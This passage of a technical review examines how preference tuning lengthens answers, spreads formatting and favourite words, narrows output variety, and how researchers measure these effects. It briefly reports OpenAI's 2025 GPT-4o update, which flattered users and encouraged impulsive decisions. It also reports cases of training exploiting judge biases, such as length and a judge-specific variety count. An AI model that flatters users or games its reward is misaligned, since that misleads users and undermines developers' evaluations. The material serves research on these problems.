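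The length-only reward produced almost the same win rates as the ordinary one, as judged by simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on the length-only reward gave 118 tokens and 56%. So the training had changed something besides length that the judges preferred. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was only 53%, though the answers were longer.

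Changes to the PPO stage limited the growth in length but did not stop it. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. On Stack, removing pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often reduced the average answer to 148 tokens, below the SFT model's 203, and the new model won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the same balancing lowered the correlation between the reward model's scores and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

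Park and colleagues found a similar effect in DPO, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of beta gave longer answers.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which adds one term to the DPO loss:

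$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,] + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

As before, $d(y)$ compares an answer's log-probability under the model and under the reference. When the preferred answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so these pairs influence training less, while pairs with a shorter preferred answer influence it more.

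A high beta also keeps answers short, but it limits other improvements. With the length penalty, models trained at a lower beta gave answers as short as those from ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5. Their win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, were higher by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. They also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model, so a model can move far from its reference without its answers becoming much longer.

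*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO calculates the likelihood of an answer so that length has less influence. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

### Whether answers still get longer

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice benchmarks. The tuned version of every model wrote longer rationales on every benchmark. The comparison doesn't separate the stages of tuning, so the increase could come from SFT, preference optimisation or both.

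A longer answer can also be what the user asked for. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays that were meant to be about 1,000 words each. The base version averaged 819 words and the tuned version 924, which is closer to the intended length.

Preference optimisation can also make answers shorter. When Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model to answer factual questions, plain DPO shortened its responses. SamPO, a version of DPO designed to remove the influence of length, reduced them to two words that gave only the chosen option. Tuning therefore often lengthens answers, but not always, and the doubling seen in small models in 2023 and 2024 is not a reliable estimate for current models.

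### Formatting

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined which internal features preference optimisation relies on. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on that turned these features up or down. They trained the add-on with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model.

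The add-on raised the share of active features concerned with style, such as lists, markdown formatting and punctuation, by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. The share concerned with ethics, safety and honesty fell by 44% and 54%, respectively. Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the add-on's changes to one group at a time. In the smaller model, the preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 when they cancelled the style changes, but only to 2.63 when they cancelled the changes to ethics and honesty features. The gap was narrower in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the ethics and honesty changes.

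The add-on therefore fit the preference data more effectively by changing style. But the fall in honesty-related features doesn't show that the models became less honest, and the larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose slightly. The add-on may also work differently from ordinary tuning, since it reduced the larger model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76% to zero, while a fully tuned SimPO model scored 78%.

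Tuning can also remove formatting, because the direction of drift depends on the training data and rewards. In the ten essays from *The Last Fingerprint*, a small sample, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 28 markdown elements and four em dashes, while the tuned version used five markdown elements and no em dashes.

Some tuned models also seem to depend on their usual way of answering. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) blocked models from using certain tokens. The answers of three instruction-tuned models got 17% to 48% worse, while those of their base versions ranged from 7% better to 11% worse. According to the paper, tuning teaches models a narrow set of answer templates, and they have no good alternative when they can't use them.

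### Overused words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and asked them to continue. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often as the base version. Its use of "nuanced" was more than 8,000% higher, at 51.4 per million words compared with 0.6, but that percentage is very uncertain because the base version used the word only once or twice in total. The evidence for a broader pattern is stronger. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did.

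Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They selected 30 pairs of model-written abstracts, matched for content and length, in which one version contained many more of the words than the other. They recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded about 47% of participants, mostly for failing attention or speed checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

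That preference would be enough to make a model habitually wordy. If the reference model produced both versions equally often, a perfectly trained model would choose the wordier one about 72% of the time with beta at 0.1, and almost always with beta at 0.01. But the experiment does not show that Meta's own raters had this preference.

### Whether preference tuning is to blame

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes the link between tuning and this style. It compares the output of 13 models with large collections of human-written text, counting 24 features of punctuation, wording and structure. On average, the models used "in conclusion" about 50 times as often as the human texts, "delve into" 37 times as often and headers 169 times as often. They used semicolons at 3% of the human rate.

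Four of the base models had a tuned counterpart. The table gives each model's average rate of use across the features, as a multiple of the human rate.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that alignment tuning neither causes the style nor can fix it, but the data do not support so strong a conclusion. A high p-value does not show that the two versions are the same, only that the test could not rule out chance. In three of the four pairs, the average more than doubled. A few extreme features also dominate the averages, which makes a real difference hard to detect. For example, the tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,100 times as often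 as its comparison text, which has almost none.

The choice of prompts also matters, because all 15 asked for an analysis or discussion of a topic such as remote work or climate change, whereas the human text covered many genres. A person answering the same prompts would probably also use more headers and write "in conclusion" more often. Mahapatra includes this mismatch in his explanation, but measuring how much of the overuse it accounts for would require human answers to the same prompts.

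His results show that base models have some of these habits too. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text did, possibly because its pretraining data included text written by earlier models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) suggests that davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, imitated human style so well because it was the last model in the comparison trained without such text. But the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall in the same comparison, so model-written pretraining text can't be the whole explanation.

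Base models were closer to human writing in other comparisons too. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which tuned models used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama imitated human text better than the tuned ones.

Most of this evidence can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the more likely cause because nobody had linked instruction tuning to overused words, but the uniform model-written answers that *SCAR* describes are a reason to suspect SFT too. The length studies and the Gemma experiment isolate the preference stage better because they start from a model that has already had SFT. They show that preference optimisation can amplify a style, even if some of it was there before.

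### Two cases at OpenAI

Developers rarely publish the causes of a change in style, but OpenAI has done so twice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

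The usual measurements did not reveal the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers were concerned about its tone and style or said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive trial results and released the update. It began restoring the earlier version three days later.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the second case, a spreading habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

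OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing these words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded answers become training examples and strengthen the habit.

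OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. OpenAI did not report a controlled test of how much each part of the loop contributed, but the GPT-5.5 result shows that removing the original cause does not remove the habit from later models.

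### Removing style from the preference data

Length penalties address only one feature of style. Yamamoto and Kawahara try to cancel style differences in general. They first train a model on new facts, then build preference pairs from questions about those facts. In each pair, the preferred answer is the correct reference answer and the rejected answer is the model's own. Many of the model's answers are also correct and differ from the reference only in length, format or wording, so ordinary DPO lowers the probability of correct answers because of their style.

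Their method, style-debiased DPO, uses a language model to judge whether each rejected answer is factually correct. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method reverses the preference and gives the pair a different weight:

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. If that share is one third, $w$ is one half, so two reversed pairs cancel one ordinary pair's push towards the preferred style. The push towards correct facts remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes the difference in style is the same in every pair. That assumption is plausible when all the preferred answers follow one template and one model wrote all the rejected ones, but less so for ordinary chat data.

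In one test, the model answered multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about long texts from memory. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training. Plain DPO never raised it by more than about 0.6 points, SamPO reached 57.3%, and style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% at its best checkpoint. Without the reversed pairs, style-debiased DPO scored 55.8%. On AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.738 with plain DPO and rose to 0.982 with style-debiased DPO. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran the AToKE test with only one random seed.

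These tests measure knowledge rather than the style of everyday answers, so they don't show that the method would prevent bullet points or favourite words from spreading in a chat model. A judge of factual correctness also couldn't easily choose the better of two stories or jokes.

Tie training (Moya and colleagues, 2026) may suit such cases better. It adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features, and chooses the preferred one at random. Since neither style is preferred more often in these pairs, they discourage the model from treating style as a sign of quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) aims to reduce the training this needs by choosing the pairs likely to most affect the model's reliance on such features.

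## Measuring variety, length and distance from the base model

No single number measures variety, style and quality together, so researchers track several. For most of the variety measures below, the model answers each prompt $K$ times, a formula turns those answers into one score, and the researcher averages the scores over many prompts. Karouzos and colleagues used four such measures in their study of Olmo 3, with 16 answers to each prompt and 500 prompts for most tasks.

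Measuring variety separately for each prompt does not detect repetition across prompts. A model could write 16 different stories for every prompt and still use the same 16 plots each time.

### Variety in wording

The simplest measure, distinct-n, counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. If the answers contain $T$ n-grams in total and $U$ different ones, the score is:

$$\text{distinct}_n = \frac{U}{T}$$

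Longer texts repeat more of their n-grams, so the score falls as answers get longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a nearly straight-line decline in several dialogue datasets. A model that merely writes more therefore appears to lose variety. The paper's correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces $T$ with the number of different n-grams one would expect from $T$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

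$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over n-grams of one to five tokens and cap the result at 1, because EAD can in theory exceed 1. The correction is small when $T$ is far below $V$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 answers of 100 tokens each, EAD divides by about 1,587 instead of 1,600. EAD also pools all the answers, so it can't distinguish a phrase that one answer repeats 16 times from a phrase that appears once in each of 16 answers.

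Self-BLEU measures the overlap between answers more directly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a text shares more n-grams with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each answer $y_i$ with all the others:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A high Self-BLEU means the answers have similar wording, so researchers often report one minus Self-BLEU as the measure of variety. Self-BLEU tends to rise with $K$, since each answer then has more references to match.

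All these measures count a paraphrase as something new. "The keeper lit the lamp" and "The lighthouse man switched on the light" share no two-word sequence, although they describe the same event.

Measures of variety in wording can also disagree. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on its own output for nine rounds. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original. But variety rose by another measure. The chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by nearly half, because the model relied less on its most common words. Srivastava recommends reporting several measures that give different weight to rare and common words, at a stated text length and alongside a separate measure of quality.

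### Variety in meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an encoder, a separate neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. The mean pairwise distance between the answers' embeddings $e_i$ is:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

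A value near 0 means all the answers have nearly the same embedding, and a value near 1 means they are unrelated. The result depends on which texts the encoder gives similar embeddings. Two stories about a lighthouse may get similar embeddings even if one ends in a rescue and the other in a murder. Many encoders also cut off long texts, so the ending may not affect the embedding.

The Vendi Score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers there are. One puts the cosines in a $K \times K$ table, divides every entry by $K$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is then:

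$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If the answers fall into groups, with answers identical within a group and unrelated across groups, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the answers. *The Vendi Score* (2022) interprets the result as the effective number of unique items, which ranges from 1 when all are identical to $K$ when all are unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues call these effective modes.

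Suppose a set of four answers consists of two answers with unrelated meanings, each appearing twice. Of the six possible pairs, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the average similarity is 1/3 and the mean distance is 0.67. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi Score of 2. The table compares this set with two others.

| Four answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
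| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Four different answers, every pair with a similarity of 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| Three identical answers and one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |

The mean distance does not distinguish the first set, which contains only two different answers, from the second, which contains four.

The Vendi Score has a similar weakness. Among 16 answers, an even split between two unrelated plots gives a score of 2. So, almost exactly, do 13 copies of one plot plus three unrelated one-off plots. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

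$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The ordinary score is the limit as the order $q$ approaches 1. Lowering the order gives rare answers more weight relative to common ones. The even split scores 2 at every order, but the lopsided set scores 3.7 at an order of 0.1 and 1.2 at infinite order. The paper recommends a small order for measuring variety and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

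A third approach asks whether the answers contradict one another. A natural language inference classifier estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Let $s_{ij}$ be the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. Averaging $1 - s_{ij}$ over every pair of answers gives the contradiction score:

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - s_{ij}\big)$$

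A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, a score near 1 means they are logically independent, and a higher score means they tend to conflict. Such classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare answers one sentence at a time, matching first with first and second with second. If one story begins with an extra sentence, every later comparison pairs the wrong sentences. Karouzos and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a high score on contested topics reflected several points of view or mere inconsistency in the model.

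### Counting distinct answers

Another option is to group answers that a reader would regard as equivalent and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this for hand-written prompts that invite different answers and for real user requests. The 20 leading models tested produced much less variety than human writers, and the larger models in a family often produced less than the smaller ones. The comparison with people gives the scores a meaningful target, but measuring how much variety tuning removed would require testing each model's base version too.

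*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) used 100 of the benchmark's prompts and describes its scoring. One prompt asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. People judged 1,100 pairs of answers to help define when two are equivalent. The variety score, distinct$_k$, is the number of groups of equivalent answers among $k$ answers. The benchmark also has a quality score, which is based on a simulated user who asks for another answer with probability $p$ after each one. If $p$ is 0.8, the user reaches the fifth answer 41% of the time, so variety that appears late adds less to the score.

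Grouping answers by meaning avoids counting rewordings of the same answer as variety. However, the number of groups depends on how similar answers must be to share a group. It also doesn't reflect the size of each group, so nine identical answers and one different one score the same as a five-five split.

### The Olmo 3 stories

The story-writing results from Karouzos and colleagues show how much these measures can conflict. The table lists the measurements for the base model, the two final tuned models and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics.

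| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero-Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against the base model | – | 97.3% | 97.3% | 49.9% |
| Wording (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Meaning (mean pairwise distance) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Effective modes (Vendi Score) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Contradiction (NLI) | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Tuning made the stories more than three times as varied in wording but less varied in meaning. By the measures of meaning, 16 stories from a tuned model contained about as much variety as 2.6 unrelated ones, down from 6.9. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express much the same content in varied words.

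Some of the apparent gain in variety of wording, as measured by EAD, may come from tuned models getting stuck in loops less often. Base models often repeat themselves, and repetition within a story lowers EAD just as repetition between stories does. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended temperature, which makes its choices more random, its EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

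The contradiction scores barely changed for Think, which Karouzos and colleagues take as evidence that its stories still differ logically. That evidence is weak, because sentences in the same position in two stories rarely imply each other, even when the plots match. The mean distance and the Vendi Score agree, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that this isn't independent confirmation, because both are computed from the same embeddings.

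### Phrasing and strategy in mathematics

Embeddings are less reliable when answers share a topic and differ only in method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied this with correct solutions to mathematics problems. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different view of it, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions, with two labels for each pair, and the two labels matched for 80% of the pairs.

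Neither overlap in two-word runs nor embedding distance tracked these labels well. One reason is that correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, such as the restated problem and the answer format. On the median problem, an average word of a solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions. The other reason is that paraphrasing also affects the measurements. When Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions, light changes to wording and notation were enough to make two versions of one approach further apart than two different approaches.

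GPT-5.2 sorted solutions by approach so that more measures could be tested. Its decisions matched the human labels 85% of the time, and using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead led to the same conclusions. Existing measures usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but they did much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

This affects training as well as evaluation. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and with DIVER, a method that adds a reward for variety in either wording or equations. Pass@k in the table is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

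| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches among 16 correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| DIVER, wording reward | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equation reward | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |

The wording reward preserved variety in wording, but the model used fewer approaches than it did after ordinary GRPO. About 81% of the later rise in wording variety came from solutions that shared an approach. The counts of approaches come from 150 problems that every 3B model could solve at least 16 times, so they are weak evidence about harder problems.

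A better measure can also stop working once it becomes a reward. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for the number of approaches a Qwen judge counted, that judge's count fell by only 18% during training, but GPT-5.2's count fell by 38%. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge recognised. A developer who trains on a variety measure therefore needs a separate one for monitoring.

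### Success within several attempts

If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts, chosen at random from the $n$, are all wrong. With two correct answers among 16, pass@8 is 77%.

Pass@k is useful when a program can check the answers, because it estimates how much a user gains from trying again. It measures coverage (how readily the model produces a good answer when sampled) rather than variety, so sixteen identical correct solutions have a pass@16 of 100%. In the Qwen experiment, GRPO raised pass@32 while the number of approaches fell. A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, and the chance of a lucky guess grows with $k$.

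### KL divergence from the base model

KL divergence needs no encoder or judge. With the base model in place of the reference, it is:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Training software usually logs the distance from the reference model, which doesn't measure the distance from the base model if the reference is an SFT model or a recent copy of the model in training.

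Nobody can compute the exact value, because the average runs over every possible answer. Developers estimate it from samples, usually by adding up a value for each token. Let $r$ be the probability of a sampled token under the base model divided by its probability under the tuned model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators:

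$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

Suppose the tuned model outputs "yes" and "no" with equal probability, while the base model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. The true KL divergence is 0.144. A sample of "yes" gives $k_1$ = 0.69 and $k_3$ = 0.19, and a sample of "no" gives $k_1$ = −0.41 and $k_3$ = 0.09. Both estimators average 0.144, but $k_3$ varies less and is never negative, which is why many developers prefer it.

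An estimator that is right on average can still give the wrong training signal. Shah and colleagues show that when a developer adds $k_1$ directly to the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference. Adding $k_1$ to the reward instead gives the correct gradient. $k_3$ gives a biased gradient in either place, including in the loss, where GRPO made it popular.

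These choices affected both stability and results when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and sometimes unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and it collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward. With $k_3$ in the loss, it was stable despite the bias, but correct gradients gave better results. The same beta in two papers may therefore correspond to quite different penalties.

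Even a perfect estimate of the KL divergence reveals little about what has changed, because a harmless habit can raise it far more than a loss of unusual answers. If tuning removes the rarest tenth of the base model's answers and leaves the proportions of the rest alone, the divergence is only 0.11. If the tuned model begins every answer with a phrase that the base model would use once in a million times, the phrase alone adds 13.8.

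The total KL divergence also grows with answer length. At 0.02 per token, it is 4 for a 200-token answer and 8 for a 400-token answer, so it helps to report the value both per token and per answer. The prompt format also matters, because a base model may give low probability to any answer that follows special chat markers. The estimate should use answers sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, since other settings change the distribution being measured.

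### Tokens per answer

Length is easier to measure, but the mean alone can mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have 200 tokens and the other five reach the 4,000-token limit. The mean is 390 tokens, although the typical answer still has 200. Reporting the median, the spread and the share of answers that hit the limit would reveal this. For models that reason before they answer, the reasoning and the final answer need separate token counts.

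When training proceeds in rounds, the growth from one round to the next is:

$$g_t = \frac{L_t}{L_{t-1}} - 1$$

Here $L_t$ is the mean number of tokens per answer after round $t$. Growth of 8% per round makes answers more than twice as long after ten rounds, though it may look harmless in any one round.

Length can also distort the variety measures, but Karouzos and colleagues report that it doesn't explain their results. For example, answers to grade-school mathematics problems averaged 137 words and answers to TruthfulQA questions 142, but their mean pairwise distances were 0.13 and 0.26. These figures compare tasks, averaged over all the models, so they don't rule out that a model's score on one task changes because its answers get longer.

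Length alone is not evidence of padding. The task may call for more detail, and one long answer may combine points that the base model would have spread over several answers. Distinguishing useful detail from padding requires comparing length with quality.

### Win rates corrected for length

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced it for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

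$$P(\text{win}\mid x) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\ell + c_x\big)$$

The term $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\ell$ increases with the difference in length, and $c_x$ adjusts for the instruction. After fitting the regression to the judge's choices, one sets $\ell$ to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions.

Suppose a model has no real advantage, so $a$ and $c_x$ are zero, but its answers are long enough to make $b\,\ell$ equal 0.8. Its raw win rate is then 69%, while its controlled win rate is 50%. If answers get longer and the raw win rate rises but the controlled one doesn't, the judge would probably not have preferred the new answers at equal length. This suggests that training is exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

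The correction brought AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. According to *RainbowPO*, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.98. But the correction has limits:

- It removes the effect of length only, so bullet points, headings or a flattering tone can still raise the score.
- It can undervalue an answer that is longer because it contains more useful information.
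- If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the regression has few comparisons at equal length and has to extrapolate.

### Fair comparisons

A comparison between a base model and its tuned version should use the same prompts, sampling temperature, number of answers, maximum length, encoder, judge and rival.

A higher temperature makes any model's answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model was 1.0. They checked that this hadn't caused the gap. Across all 15 tasks, the lower temperature reduced the base model's variety in meaning by 11% on average, far less than tuning did. The check covers only the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety the tuned models would regain at a higher temperature.

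Some scores rise with the number of answers. If a model chooses evenly among 16 unrelated plots, four stories will contain 3.6 different plots on average, and 16 stories will contain 10.3. The Vendi Score and pass@k also rise with more answers. Mean pairwise distance has the same expected value for any number of answers, but it is noisier when there are few answers.

### Reading the measures together

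The table gives possible interpretations for some combinations of changes in these measures since the start of preference training. The interpretations are rules of thumb, not tested thresholds.

| Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Tokens per answer | Variety in meaning | KL from base | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Up slightly | Better answers with few side effects |
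| Up | Flat | Up | Flat | Up | The judge is probably rewarding length |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | Up | The extra length may be useful, so read some answers |
| Up | Up | Flat | Down | Up | Better answers from a narrower range, so check whether the lost ones were any good |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Down | Up | Variety is falling for no gain, so consider an earlier checkpoint |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | Up | Probably a change in wording or format, so count common phrases and markdown |
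| Down | Down | Any | Any | Up sharply | Possible overoptimisation, where further training on the reward lowers real quality |

The Olmo 3 stories look most like the case of better answers from a narrower range. But Karouzos and colleagues used an ordinary win rate, so some of the 97% could reflect length or formatting. The fall in variety also doesn't measure how many of the lost stories were worth keeping, which would require judging their quality.

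## At which training stage variety is lost, and how much of the loss is real

In the Olmo 3 models, most of the loss of variety had happened by the end of SFT, before any preference training. It is harder to establish how much of the loss matters, because some of the missing answers were wrong or useless and others may still appear as parts of longer ones. But the correct answers, compared on their own, also became more alike on most of the tasks researchers checked.

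### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model, the Think and Instruct models after each of their three training stages, and six RL-Zero models. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and conversations on contested topics. The table gives the average change in variety in meaning (the mean pairwise distance between answers) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

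| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi Score, 16 answers from the base model had about as much variety as 3.4 unrelated answers, compared with about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

The Allen Institute trained Instruct from the Think model after SFT, not directly from the base model. That Think model had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and SFT on the Instruct data raised the average to 62%. The −38 in the Instruct row is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, and DPO was the first stage of Instruct's own training to lower the average.

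The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, the largest loss came at SFT on nine of the 15 tasks and at DPO on the other six. DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, but added 21 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where reinforcement learning then removed 37.

Reinforcement learning slightly raised variety in Think and slightly lowered it in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty lets a model rediscover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither line had a KL penalty at this stage and only Think regained variety.

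The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but most of them also learned less. Their first answers on GSM8K were correct 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that barely changes will keep its variety. The one exception was a coding version trained for longer. It raised first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its answers were still slightly more varied than the base model's.

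### The role of the SFT data

Think and Instruct went through the same three steps but lost variety at different stages, which suggests that the method alone does not determine the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. They advise against using SFT data from only one or two teacher models when variety matters.

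There is a mathematical reason to expect this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a distribution $p$ over answers, that chance is:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split evenly between two answers, two of them will agree half the time. A model that splits 80 to 20 agrees with itself 68% of the time, or 1.36 times as often. The paper proves that when $p$ is the source of the training examples and $q$ is the model, the difference between the two chances has an upper limit:

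$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]}$$

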